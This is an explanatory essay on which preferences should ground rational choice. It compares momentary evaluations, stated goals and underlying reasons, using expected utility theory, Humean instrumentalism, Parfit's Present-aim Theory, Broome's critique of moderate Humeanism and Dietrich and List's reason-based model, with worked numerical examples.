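# Which preferences should ground rational choice: underlying reasons, stated goals or momentary evaluations

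## Why must a theory of rational choice select among a person's preferences?

A theory of rational choice is an account of what a person should do, given their beliefs and preferences. Philosophers, economists and psychologists use such theories, and most of them take the preferences as a starting point. Dietrich and List (2010), in *Where do preferences come from?*, remark that the standard theory shows with great precision how to act on given preferences but "says little about where those preferences come from". But some of a person's many preferences conflict, some change from week to week, and some rest on mistakes, so anyone who applies the theory to an actual person has to decide which preferences to use. The selected preferences are the person's basic preferences, and they are the standard for judging the person's other preferences. Together they form the theory's preferential basis.

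### Preferences, outcomes and utility

To prefer tea to coffee is to rank tea above coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation. It is subjective because it belongs to someone, so "Ann prefers tea" is a different claim from "tea is better". It is comparative, so wanting tea is not enough for Ann to prefer it, since she may want coffee more. People also rank things in one respect at a time, as when a client ranks one house design first on cost and another first on looks. Unless the text says otherwise, "preference" here means the ranking a person arrives at after considering everything.

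A person ranks outcomes, the ways things may turn out after a choice. An outcome has to include everything the person cares about. In *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman says he has no preference between "a cup of coffee" and "a bottle of beer" without more detail, because his preference depends on the time of day, the food and the weather. He could rank coffee with breakfast against beer with breakfast.

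A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the person prefers. If the numbers reflect only the order of preference, they are of little use for risky choices. Suppose one gamble offers even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and another offers even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The first averages 3 and the second 2.5. But changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the outcomes in the same order and raises the second gamble's average to 5, above the first. For risky choices, the numbers must therefore also reflect how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another.

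The usual way to find such numbers is to ask about lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) works through the case of someone who likes Cardiff best for a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. Offer this person a choice between Bangkok and a lottery whose prizes are Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the odds until the two seem equally good. If that happens when the chance of Cardiff is three quarters, then Bangkok lies three quarters of the way up the scale. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 it gets 4, and the second scale is as good as the first, since the zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. (Representation theorems state the conditions under which a person's preferences fit such a scale.)

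The expected utility of an option is the sum of its possible utilities, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁ × u₁ + p₂ × u₂ + …

According to expected utility theory, a person should choose the option with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the outcome's probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls this the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, or rationality in choosing means to one's ends.

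In the lecture notes *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Wolfgang Schwarz uses "utility" to mean how much a person wants an outcome, whatever the motive. Utility in this sense is neither pleasure nor welfare, though writers long treated the three as the same. A mother who knowingly takes on hardship for her children may be choosing what has the highest utility for her.

An intrinsic preference is a preference for something for its own sake, and an extrinsic preference is a preference for something for the sake of something else. A shopper who picks fluoride toothpaste in the belief that fluoride prevents cavities has an extrinsic preference for it. If the shopper stopped believing this, the preference would probably disappear, but the shopper would still want healthy teeth. That preference may also be extrinsic, if the shopper wants healthy teeth only to avoid pain. The preference not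 to be in pain is plausibly intrinsic.

### The same theory, a different basis

Ines, a hypothetical nurse, has two job offers. One is a hospital post with a 60% chance of promotion, and the other is a clinic post with certain terms. She says her goal is pay. The hospital would pay the most if she were promoted and the least if she were not, with the clinic in between.

Before she signs anything, Ines thinks about why she wants one job more than another. She finds that she cares about getting to know her patients over months and about having her evenings free. She also cares about money, but less. For these reasons, she ranks the clinic job above the hospital job, even if the hospital job comes with a promotion.

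| Outcome | Utility from her stated goal | Utility from her reasons after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, promoted | 100 | 50 |
| Hospital, not promoted | 40 | 20 |
| Clinic | 60 | 55 |

On the first set of numbers the hospital has an expected utility of 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 40 = 76, against 60 for the clinic, and Ines should take the hospital post. On the second set the hospital comes to 0.6 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 38, against 55, and she should take the clinic. (Only comparisons within a column mean anything. The 76 and the 55 belong to different scales.)

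Ines's beliefs about the jobs are the same in both calculations, and so is the theory. Better information about the odds would not settle the matter. If pay is the basis, the hospital stays ahead as long as the chance of promotion is above one in three. If her considered reasons are the basis, the clinic would win by 55 to 50 even if promotion were guaranteed. Ines has to know which column to use, and the instruction to maximise expected utility does not determine that.

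### Two demands on a basis

Selecting among preferences is hard because a theory must meet two demands, each of which rules out an easy answer. It must be able to criticise at least some of the preferences people actually have, and it must stay connected to what they care about. Christoph Lumer presents these demands together in *Which Preferences Shall Be the Basis of Rational Decision?* (1998).

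A theory of rational choice runs into trouble if it takes the easiest approach and treats all of a person's preferences as basic. In the essay *Internal and external reasons*, Bernard Williams describes a man who wants a gin and tonic and believes that the bottle in front of him contains gin, when it actually contains petrol. The man prefers mixing this stuff with tonic and drinking it to leaving it alone, which makes sense given his belief. Still, Williams finds it natural to say that the man has no reason to drink it and only thinks he has. A theory that treated all his preferences as basic could not agree, because it would have to give his preference for drinking what is in the bottle the same standing as his preference for not drinking petrol. It also could not assign the outcome a single number, because he ranks drinking what is in the bottle high and drinking petrol low, and here they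 are the same event.

Preferences can also clash without any false belief. A stamp collector might prefer stamp A to stamp B, B to C, and C to A, and be willing to pay ten cents for any swap she prefers. If she starts with A, she will pay to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A, ending with the same stamp and thirty cents less. This assumes that she keeps paying regardless of what she has already spent, which is open to dispute. Even without that assumption, if all three preferences stay in the basis, there is no utility function to maximise, because A would need a higher number than B, B a higher number than C, and C a higher number than A.

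Philosophers disagree about how far criticism of preferences should go. Followers of David Hume, the eighteenth-century philosopher who denied that reason alone can oppose a passion, hold that preferences are open to criticism only where they are extrinsic or inconsistent. *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998) gives a case that even a Humean can criticise. Someone wants to be rid of a headache, knows that only aspirin will help, has no competing aim, and refuses the aspirin. A preference for eating mud is harder to criticise. If the person's wishes are consistent and they fully grasp what eating mud is like, a defender of preferences may say we should stop calling the preference irrational. Critics think this accepts too many preferences as rational. Both sides would still stop a man who wants gin from drinking petrol by mistake.

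The opposite answer, to set preferences aside and judge choices by some other standard, could require people to pursue things they do not care about. Fehige and Wessels imagine Mary, who does not like spinach and does not believe that eating it would serve any of her other ends. They write that a conception of reason that required her to eat it anyway would be "dictatorial", and that nobody would want to apply it to their own affairs. Such a conception could still have the form of a theory of preference. For example, it might rank actions by how much knowledge they bring, assign numbers to the ranking and require everyone to maximise, including people who do not care about knowledge at all.

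Williams gives a stronger example, from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family urges him to join the army because all his male ancestors were soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and nothing else he cares about would lead him, on reflection, to enlist. His family may insist that there is a reason for him to join anyway. But Williams argues that a reason for action must be something a person could act on, and the truth of the family's claim could never by itself explain anything Owen did, since on their view the claim is true whether or not he is moved. One reply is that a rational person is disposed to do whatever there is reason to do, so Owen would be moved once he came to believe the claim. Williams thinks this only postpones the problem, because nobody has yet explained what Owen would be coming to believe.

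The second demand requires a connection with what the person cares about, but this need not be a wish the person admits to. The connection may depend on deliberation or on wishes the person has overlooked. Williams allows that we may tell someone to take a medicine even if they consistently deny any interest in health, because we think that "at some level" they must want to be well.

Meeting both demands is difficult because a theory needs grounds for rejecting any preference. If those grounds come from outside the person, the criticism begins to resemble the Wingraves' pressure on Owen. In the petrol case they come from inside, since the man's own preference for gin over petrol counts against drinking what is in the bottle. So a theory that respects both demands must select some of a person's preferences, or something behind them, as the basis for judging the rest.

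### Three candidates

The first candidate for the basis of rational choice is the momentary evaluation, the answer a person gives at one time, in one setting, about what is better for them. If Ines leaves the hospital interview and a friend asks which post she would rather have, her answer is a momentary evaluation. It already reflects whatever is on her mind, and we can use it without a theory of why she gave it.

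Stated goals are the ends a person is aware of and names when asked. Ines's stated goal is pay. Such a goal applies to more than one occasion, and other people can use it. For example, a careers adviser who knows Ines's goal can rank jobs for her that she has never heard of.

An underlying reason is a feature or criterion that explains why a person prefers one thing to another and that could apply to many choices. Dietrich and List model preferences in roughly this way. In their example, someone chooses among four cakes by whether each is sweet and whether it is healthy. If this person likes both properties but puts health first, that determines the order of all four cakes, and the healthy but unsweetened cake ranks above the sweet but unhealthy one. For Ines, time with her patients would be such a reason, and it would bear on a choice of ward or working hours as much as on the choice between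 these two posts.

### Rational, good for the person, and moral

Which preferences should ground rational choice is a separate question from what is good for the person choosing. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, mentions a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and the marriage would be doomed. The marriage would not benefit her, but given what she believes, it may still be rational for her to accept a proposal. A rational choice can also be bad for someone who knows the relevant facts. People care about their relatives, justice and traditions, so a choice that serves their preferences well may leave them worse off. If Ines took a badly paid post for her patients' sake and wore herself out, her choice could be rational but bad for her.

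Schwarz adds the case of a person in an abusive relationship who does degrading things out of a strong desire to please a partner. The actions may fit the desire exactly. On Schwarz's account, the fault lies in the desire, which manipulation has produced, and basing utility on whatever a person wants does not mean endorsing those wants. A more selective theory might exclude the desire from the start, but its defenders would then have to explain why the desire is not really the person's own, or why it should not count even though it is.

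Morality raises a further question because it has to consider everyone a choice affects. Fehige and Wessels believe that morality is at bottom about welfare, and welfare about preferences, but they treat this as a position that needs defending. Their hardest example is a person who wants to exterminate a racial minority. If the wish is consistent and the person knows what it involves, it is not irrational under a theory that criticises only mistakes and inconsistencies, and the case against acting on it has to come from morality. Anyone who wants to call the wish irrational needs a basis for rational choice that excludes it, and has to show that the exclusion is not just a moral judgement under another name.

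## Why not use the preferences a person has at the moment of choice?

The surest way to keep moral judgements out of a theory of rational choice is to exclude as few preferences as possible. A theorist who takes this approach starts with what the person wants at the moment of choice, drops any preferences based on factual mistakes, checks that the rest are consistent, and computes the utilities from them. Versions of this view are common in economics and philosophy, and the best-known argument for it is nearly three centuries old.

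### Reason as a judge of means

In *Of the influencing motives of the will*, Hume argues that reasoning only discovers what is true or false, including what causes what. A merchant adds up his accounts to find out what sum will pay a debt. The result affects what he does because he already wants to pay. If he didn't care about the debt or anything connected with it, knowing the sum could not motivate him to act.

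Hume's second step is to argue that desires, which he calls "passions", do not represent the world as being a certain way, as beliefs do, and so cannot be false. When he is angry, he writes, he no more refers to some other object than when he is thirsty or "more than five foot high". Hume allows that people can call a passion unreasonable only if it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or if the person chooses means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thinks, the fault lies in the judgement. He concludes that it is not contrary to reason "to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the ...".

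Hume's explanation for why people feel torn between reason and desire is that some desires, such as the love of life or kindness to children, are so calm that people mistake them for reason. On his view, someone who controls a fit of anger for the sake of a long-term plan is acting on a calm desire instead of the anger.

The philosopher Derek Parfit thought the argument failed because it assumes that all reasoning is about what to believe. He held that there are also reasons for acting, and that a desire could be irrational simply because it gives the person no good reason to act on it. Hume's followers can answer that this assumes something other than desire can make an action worth doing, which they deny. The fact that desires are not true or false doesn't settle the matter for either side.

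### The Present-aim Theory

Parfit stated the Humean view more exactly. He used the name "Present-aim Theory" for a family of views on which a person's reasons depend on their aims at the time of acting. According to the instrumental version, each person has most reason to do whatever would best fulfil their present desires, including intentions and projects.

Only intrinsic desires count, meaning desires for something for its own sake. If a man wants to join a library just to meet a librarian, he has no unfulfilled desire left once a friend has introduced them. Stronger desires count for more, but several weaker desires can together outweigh a stronger one. An option that would fulfil three desires of strength 2 each is better than one that would fulfil a single desire of strength 5, by 6 to 5.

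These rules already handle the petrol and spinach cases. The man's desire to drink what is in the bottle doesn't count because it is extrinsic, and Mary has no desire that eating spinach would fulfil.

The instrumental theory relies on the desires a person has now, but those desires can be about other people and about any time. This makes the theory different from selfishness, though the two are easy to confuse. Parfit imagines choosing a painful death to save several strangers, even though he knows that otherwise the rest of his life would be worth living and free of remorse. If saving them is what he most wants, the theory supports his choice. Similarly, a person might have a pain that will end for good in one minute. Pressing a button would stop it at once, but it would return within minutes and last fifty years. If the person now cares about those fifty years, the theory gives them good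 reason not to press the button.

Parfit's argument for counting only present desires starts from an assumption that egoists share, that a reason for one person need not be a reason for another. If reasons can depend on who is acting, he asks, why can't they also depend on when? A person making a decision asks "What should I do now?", and "now" refers to a particular time just as "I" refers to a particular person. An egoist can reply that my future desires will still be mine, unlike my neighbour's.

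Fehige (2001), in *Instrumentalism*, defends a related view with an argument about welfare. Instrumentalism is the doctrine that people can choose means more or less rationally but that their ends are neither rational nor irrational. The argument begins with a writer who spends her last months in agony finishing a book she wants people to read after her death. The minute she dies, someone throws the typescript away. Fehige thinks this harms her, although she never experiences it, and infers that a person's good consists in getting what he or she wants, which for everybody includes pleasure. Since it is irrational not to do what one believes is best for oneself, Fehige concludes that it is rational to do what one believes will best fulfil one's desires.

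The argument's weak step is from welfare to desire. Someone who thinks Ines would harm herself by wearing herself out for her patients, however much she wanted to help them, will not accept that her welfare is whatever fulfils her desires. Fehige also reverses the case of the person who refuses the aspirin. If taking an aspirin would fulfil none of a man's past, present or future desires, it is hard to explain to him why he should take it.

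Fehige's account of desire, however, gives less support to momentary evaluations than one might expect. On this account, to desire something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when thinking of it fully and vividly, or at least more pleasure than when thinking of its opposite in the same way. A plumber absorbed in a dripping tap still cares about his children, because the thought of their happiness would please him if he turned to it. A mere tendency to act is not enough, so an action is not yet reasonable just because the thought of maximising the number of garden chairs in the world causes someone to perform it.

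It follows that people can be wrong about their own desires. Fehige discusses a politician who plans to help homeless people for the publicity, thinks harder about how they live, and finds that he wants to help whether or not it gets him elected. Fehige holds that the politician has discovered an end he already had, while the philosopher Henry Richardson, who invented the case, holds that he has adopted a new one. On either account, the answer he would have given at the start was a poor guide to what he should do. How far such reflection can go is the problem of informed preferences. Fehige calls his position "moderate instrumentalism". For simplicity, he also counts past and future desires, so it is not strictly a version of the Present-aim Theory.

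### What a representation theorem proves

Decision theory may seem to offer present preferences a further kind of support, since it can turn a consistent set of them into a utility function. The results that make this possible are representation theorems. They begin with conditions, called axioms, on a person's preferences over gambles. In Wedgwood's *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* the main ones include:

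- Completeness: for any two prospects, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: anyone who prefers A to B also prefers "A if the coin lands heads, C if tails" to "B if heads, C if tails", provided that the coin has no bearing on the preference between A and B.

If the preferences satisfy the full list, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. The function is unique except for its zero and its unit. Any other function that does the job has the form

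v = a × u + b, where a is greater than 0.

The example of the holidaymaker who likes Cardiff best shows how little the numbers add. The holidaymaker's utilities are 1 for Cardiff, 0.75 for Bangkok and 0 for Amsterdam. One new gamble gives even chances of Bangkok and Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. A second gives a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam, so its expected utility is 0.4. The holidaymaker should therefore prefer the second.

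The same result follows without utilities. Bangkok's utility of 0.75 only recorded the holidaymaker's indifference between Bangkok and a 75% chance of Cardiff. By independence, that chance can replace Bangkok in the first gamble, which then amounts to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, less than the 40% chance in the second gamble. If the holidaymaker still prefers the first gamble, his or her preferences are inconsistent, but the theorem doesn't determine which of them to give up.

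The numbers also can't justify preferring Cardiff. If someone would rather see the world destroyed than scratch a finger, and their other preferences are consistent with this one, they have a utility function too. It assigns a higher number to the destruction of the world because they prefer it, so using that number to defend the preference would be circular.

Wedgwood contrasts a formalist reading of utility, on which a utility function merely redescribes a ranking, with a realist one, on which the strength of a preference is a psychological fact and the ranking is evidence of it. A realist can explain the choice of the second gamble by how strongly the person wants to see Cardiff, but this does not justify the choice, because wanting something strongly does not make it worth wanting. The formalist has an additional problem, since every version of the proof requires a ranking of infinitely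 many prospects, and nobody has one when choosing a holiday. Actual preferences at the moment of choice are therefore too few to fix a unique utility function in the formalist's sense.

### A pattern of choice or a judgement

Theorists also disagree about what "preference" means in these theorems. On the behavioural reading, preferring A to B means choosing A over B, or being disposed to do so if offered both. On the judgement reading, it means judging A better than B, all things considered.

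In *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, the philosopher Johanna Thoma (2021) defends the behavioural reading for explaining and modelling what people do. People choose from habit, impulse, duty or long calculation, and Thoma points out that the same formal theory can describe all of these choices if they are consistent. Researchers have also applied it to rats and pigeons. A theorist who treats preferences as judgements has to leave out anyone who chooses consistently without judging.

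Thoma's main argument is that the preferences in decision theory are too detailed to be attitudes people plausibly hold, even when they choose deliberately and for reasons. We ordinarily explain why someone drinks from a mug by saying that they want coffee. But outcomes in decision theory have to include everything that matters to the choice, so the corresponding preference is for coffee in the morning, on a day when the person is not running late, with enough left for a flatmate, and so on. Thoma thinks it is better to treat these preferences as a record of choices and infer simpler attitudes from the pattern. If someone takes the coffee except when the flatmate would go without, we can infer that they like coffee and care somewhat about the flatmate.

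The case for the judgement reading is strongest for a person who is deciding what to do. *Judgementalism about normative decision theory* (Thoma 2019) sets out Richard Bradley's version of this case, from *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017). Bradley argues that only mental states and judgements can meet or fail the consistency conditions of rationality, and that someone deliberating is trying to work out which option is desirable. Predicting one's own behaviour would not help with that. According to Buchak's (2009) review of *Decision Theory and Rationality*, José Luis Bermúdez makes the related complaint that if preference is simply what choice reveals, the theory places too little restriction on what a person may choose in a new situation.

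If Ines's preference for the hospital is a pattern of choice, asking for her reasons means asking what produces the pattern, and the answer will refer to attitudes that are not preferences in the theory's sense. If her preference is a judgement, she reached it by weighing pay, patients and evenings, and may have weighed them badly. Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, argues that preferences between options come near the end of deliberation and can misrepresent what a person cares about. Someone might even prefer an option that is worse than the alternative in some respect they care about and better in none. Telling this person to follow the preference just because they have it would be bad advice.

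### Coherence without limits

A person's present preferences can be free of factual error and perfectly consistent, and still be about anything. Parfit imagines a man who cares about his pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to whatever will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, even though he knows how much the agony will hurt and that he will mind it when it comes. His preferences violate none of the axioms. Parfit calls the pattern irrational and favours a "critical" version of the Present-aim Theory, in which some desires give a person no reason to act.

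Followers of Hume have to accept that the Tuesday man chooses rationally. Fehige accepts a milder case, closer to the wish to eat mud, in which someone wants to count blades of grass and doing so affects nothing else they want. In practice it usually would affect something else, such as their wish not to be stared at. Cases that are awkward for the Humean view are therefore rare, but that does not do much to answer someone who thinks the Tuesday man is irrational.

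A more damaging objection concerns consistency, the one requirement that most Humeans still want to impose. In *Can a Humean be moderate?*, Broome (1993) distinguishes extreme Humeans, who place no limits on preferences, from moderate ones, who hold that no single preference is irrational but some combinations are. Broome argues that anyone who holds the moderate position is committed to the extreme one.

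*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou 2018) discusses the case of Maurice, who chooses between two options at a time. He chooses home over Rome, Rome over mountaineering, and mountaineering over home. His preferences therefore form a cycle, and no utility function can represent them.

Maurice replies that there are really four outcomes. Staying at home when he could have gone mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when he could have gone to Rome would not. Once we separate these, the cycle disappears:

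| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, when the alternative was Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, when the alternative was mountaineering | 0 |

Maurice now chooses the outcome with the higher number in all three choices. His explanation is reasonable, and redescribing the outcomes is plainly right in some cases. For example, a guest who would take a large apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, may still leave the large apple for the host when choosing between the two apples. Taking the large apple and leaving the host the small one is a different outcome from taking the large apple and leaving an orange.

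But redescribing outcomes in this way removes every cycle. The stamp collector who kept paying to swap stamps could call her outcomes "A when the alternative was B", "B when the alternative was A", and so on for the other pairs. Her three comparisons would then involve six outcomes, each occurring in only one comparison. Transitivity applies only where two comparisons share an outcome, as when she prefers A to B and B to C, so she could not violate it whatever she chose.

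Without a limit on how outcomes can be redescribed, any pattern of choices meets the requirement. Broome offers two possible limits. We could count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Or we could allow any distinction but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing justifies a preference. Both limits assume that some preferences are rational in themselves and others are not, which a Humean denies. Broome concludes that a moderate Humean must become an extreme one or stop being a Humean.

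James Dreier, whose reply Mamou discusses, proposes to judge Maurice's preferences by his own concerns. They are rational if he cares how staying at home compares with the particular alternative he turned down, and irrational if he had not noticed the cycle, or had noticed it but did not care about that relation. Dreier's test is whether Maurice would rank "home, when the alternative was Rome" above mountaineering, although nobody could ever offer him that choice. Mamou objects that the test misclassifies some people. Another traveller might make the same three choices because being in Rome makes her homesick when she knows she could have stayed at home. Her choices seem just as reasonable, but her reason has nothing to do with cowardice or mountains, so she may fail the test.

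Mamou's own defence of the Humean is simpler, and starts from the point that decision theorists have always assumed that the description of a choice includes everything relevant to the person choosing. Whether a given description does so is a separate question that belongs to a theory of how people represent their options. A Humean can therefore reject a bad description without calling any preference irrational.

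I find no contradiction in that defence, but it is expensive for anyone who wanted to rely on present rankings alone.

We can tell Maurice's good excuse from the stamp collector's empty one only if we know which features of the options each of them cares about, and we can't determine that from their choices. According to Buchak's review, Bermúdez objects that we can apply Broome's first limit only if we already know which preferences are rational, which is what a theory of rational choice was meant to establish.

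### The person's own authority

Defenders of present preferences can still ask who is entitled to overrule those preferences. Fehige thinks it would be presumptuous for a conception of rationality to approve of collecting stamps and disapprove of collecting coins. People want different things, and an observer who finds someone's aims strange usually just has different aims. People also have to make decisions before all their judgements are correct. As Bradley writes, in a passage quoted by Thoma, "We are where we are, with the judgements that we have arrived at".

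The critics' own standards can also look arbitrary. Parfit thinks it irrational to care greatly about strangers who live within a mile of one's home and very little about those just beyond, because their suffering is no different. Yet he accepts greater concern for members of one's own community, which also has a boundary. A Humean will ask why only the second boundary is acceptable, and whether the reason is anything more than the familiarity of the attitude.

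These are good reasons for other people to be slow to override Ines's choice, but they are less helpful to Ines herself. If she leaves the interview preferring the hospital and wonders whether she is right, it does not help her to hear that the preference is hers. Her goal of higher pay and her concern for her patients are also hers, and she can use either to question the preference without accepting anyone else's standard. She may also have a practical reason to question it, since a preference she has straight after an interview might change by the following week.

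## What does it mean to base a choice on underlying reasons?

What Ines looks for in a job probably changes more slowly than a preference she forms after an interview. A theorist could treat those longer-lasting reasons as basic and work out from them which post she should prefer. Lumer proposed a basis of this kind in 1998. He pointed out that decision theorists had treated different sets of preferences as basic, and so arrived at very different utility functions, but had rarely discussed which set to use. He starts from general principles for selecting basic preferences and derives from them twelve conditions that such a set should meet.

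Lumer calls one of the principles epistemic rationalisation. The phrase suggests correcting preferences by correcting the beliefs behind them, as when the man who wants gin learns that the bottle contains petrol. One of the twelve conditions is to take over only intrinsic preferences. Another is to take over the criteria underlying those preferences, not the individual preferences themselves.

One reason to leave out extrinsic preferences is that including them counts the same thing twice. If Ines wants higher pay only so that she can buy a flat, a theory that assigns utility to both the pay and the flat gives the flat too much weight. An extrinsic preference also contains a guess about what leads to what, and expected utility theory already handles such guesses through its probabilities. A theory that leaves out extrinsic preferences needs an account of what people want for its own sake.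 *Intrinsic Desirabilities*, Antonella Corradini's reply to Lumer in the volume edited by Fehige and Wessels, is on this subject.

### From single wishes to criteria

Suppose Ines would rather have this Thursday evening free than work overtime. The criterion behind that preference might be how much free time a job leaves her.

Such a criterion covers cases she has never considered. If a school offers her a post with daytime hours, modest pay and the same pupils for years, her criteria imply a preference she has not yet formed. A few criteria could also generate the ranking of infinitely many options that representation theorems require.

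Criteria also reveal inconsistencies that are hard to see in single preferences. Ines may prefer the clinic to the hospital because it leaves her evenings free. She may also prefer a well-paid night post elsewhere to a day post that pays slightly more than the clinic. These two preferences concern four different jobs, so they can't violate transitivity. But if the difference in pay is the same in both cases, she has let free evenings outweigh that difference in the first choice and not in the second. Either something else distinguishes the jobs or she has made a mistake. She can also examine the criterion itself. If she wanted her evenings free for a choir that has since closed, she may find that they matter less than she thought.

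Another advantage of basing choices on underlying reasons is that this can exclude passing desires, which a theory that counted every intrinsic desire of the moment would have to include. Lumer (2005), in *Intentions Are Optimality Beliefs*, suggests that strong emotions can create additional intrinsic desires that last only as long as the emotion. People who act on these desires may disregard their stable, long-term criteria, which is one way of acting against their own better judgement.

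An intrinsic preference can have criteria behind it, because a criterion need not be a further end. A patient who wants to avoid an injection's sting for its own sake may still rank two stings by how intense they are and how long they last. Those criteria explain the ranking, even though the patient does not avoid the pain in order to achieve something else. Lumer's request for such criteria may seem odd if "intrinsic" is read as the logician Georg Henrik von Wright used it. According to Dietrich and List, he called preferences "extrinsic" if they are based on certain reasons and "intrinsic" if they are not, so on his usage Lumer would be asking for the reasons behind preferences that have none.

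Attachments to particular things are harder to fit into this account. A widow may refuse to exchange her wedding ring for a perfect copy, although the copy has every general feature she likes about the original. Her reason is that her husband gave her this ring. Because that reason applies to almost nothing else, replacing her single preference with a criterion brings little benefit.

### Reasons and their weights

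*A reason-based theory of rational choice* (Dietrich and List, 2013) gives the most developed formal account of underlying reasons. It defines a motivating reason as a proposition that may affect how a person ranks the options of which it is true. If someone goes to a café because they crave coffee, "coffee is available there" is a motivating reason. The set of reasons that motivate a person at a given time is the person's motivational state, M.

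The other component is a weighing relation, which ranks combinations of reasons. Someone might rank "I have enough food" together with "I am healthy" above either of them alone. Write M(x) for the reasons in M that are true of option x. The person's preferences then follow a single rule:

In state M, x ≽ y if and only if M(x) ≥ M(y).

The sign ≽ means that the person prefers x to y or is indifferent between them, and ≥ means that the weighing relation ranks the first combination at least as high as the second. In words, a person prefers the option whose motivating reasons weigh more. Reasons that are true of an option but do not motivate the person have no effect on the preference.

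If the hospital were certain to promote Ines, only the hospital would offer higher pay and only the clinic would offer free evenings. She gives free evenings more weight than higher pay, and either one more weight than no reason at all.

| What motivates Ines | Reasons true of the hospital | Reasons true of the clinic | Her preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | Higher pay | None | Hospital |
| Pay and evenings | Higher pay | Free evenings | Clinic |
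| Evenings | None | Free evenings | Clinic |
| Neither | None | None | Indifferent |

She prefers the hospital when she thinks only about pay, but prefers the clinic once her evenings also matter to her. She ranks free evenings above higher pay throughout, so her preference changes while her weighing relation stays the same. She need not have learned anything, since she may have known the clinic's hours from the start.

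In standard decision theory, preferences between fully described outcomes are fixed, and only new information can change a person's ranking of uncertain prospects. A defender of that theory could say that Ines has learned what her evenings are worth to her. Dietrich and List doubt that new information can explain every change of preference. A person who updates probabilities in the standard way must already have considered every relevant possibility, but people sometimes begin to care about something that had never occurred to them. They also give the example of a man fighting alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts how the sight of wine would affect him. He expects his motives to change without any new information about wine.

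The model also applies to risky choices if the weighing relation is replaced with a function W that assigns a number to each combination of reasons. The utility of an outcome x in state M is then W(M(x)). Suppose that Ines assigns 3 to free evenings, 2 to higher pay and 0 to no reasons, and that her promotion at the hospital, which brings the higher pay, is again only 60% likely. The hospital's expected utility is 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2 whenever pay motivates her. The clinic's is 0 if only pay motivates her and 3 if free evenings do too. Standard expected utility theory is the special case in which M never changes and is large enough to allow any assignment of utilities to outcomes.

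### Two principles and a theorem

Anyone can draw up a table like the one for Ines, so Dietrich and List ask when a person's preferences really do fit a single weighing relation. Their answer uses two principles. According to the first, a person is indifferent between two options if the same motivating reasons are true of both:

If M(x) = M(y), then x ~ y in state M.

The second principle is about what happens when further reasons begin to motivate the person, so that M grows into a larger set M′. If none of the added reasons is true of x or of y, the preference between x and y stays the same:

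If a person bases their preferences on a larger set of reasons, but none of the added reasons is true of either of two options, then their ranking of those two options stays the same.

For example, if Ines begins to care whether a job includes a company car, this should not affect her ranking of two jobs without one.

The theorem assumes that if two sets of reasons could each motivate a person, the set of reasons common to both could too. It also assumes that the person's preferences are complete and transitive within each motivational state. Dietrich and List prove that, under these assumptions, the preferences satisfy both principles if and only if a single weighing relation generates them in every state by the rule above.

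An example shows why the condition matters. Suppose Ines can be in the state {pay, evenings} or the state {evenings, patients}, but her evenings never motivate her alone. She compares a job whose only attraction is free evenings with a job that has no attractions. She could prefer the first job in one state and the second job in the other without violating either principle, because neither state contains the other. No single weighing relation could then describe her, since it would have to rank free evenings both above and below nothing. If her evenings could motivate her alone, she would have some preference between the two jobs in that state. The second principle would then require the same preference in both larger states, because neither pay nor patients is true of either job, so her preferences could not conflict in this way.

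The theorem does not guarantee that the weighing relation is transitive, even though the preferences in each state are. Dietrich and List show this with three cars:

- a Monster Hummer, which is fast and big
- a Sports Beetle, which is fast and environmentally friendly
- a Family Hybrid, which is big and environmentally friendly

A buyer motivated by speed and size might prefer the Beetle to the Hybrid, putting speed above size. When motivated by size and the environment, the same buyer might prefer the Hummer to the Beetle, putting size above the environment. When motivated by speed and the environment, the buyer might prefer the Hybrid to the Hummer, putting the environment above speed. This cycle can persist because every car has exactly two of the features, so the buyer never has to rank all three features individually in one motivational state. The weighing relation can always be transitive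 if, for every possible combination of reasons, there is an option with exactly those reasons.

The car example also helps explain why the traveller Maurice's choices between home, Rome and mountaineering formed a cycle. If only the features that distinguish two cars motivate the buyer when comparing them, the buyer will choose the Beetle over the Hybrid, the Hybrid over the Hummer and the Hummer over the Beetle. Similarly, Maurice may care about looking like a coward only when mountaineering is one of the options. The reasons that each choice brings to mind can explain the cycle, but they don't show that the choices are rational.

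Dietrich and List argue that their model becomes testable once someone adds a hypothesis about the motivating reasons. This is their reply to critics who may suspect that a theorist can explain anything by changing those reasons at will. For example, if at most three features can motivate a person at once, there are at most 2³ = 8 combinations of those features, so the person's ranking can have at most eight levels. Finding a ninth level would refute the hypothesis, provided that preferences show up in choices in the usual way.

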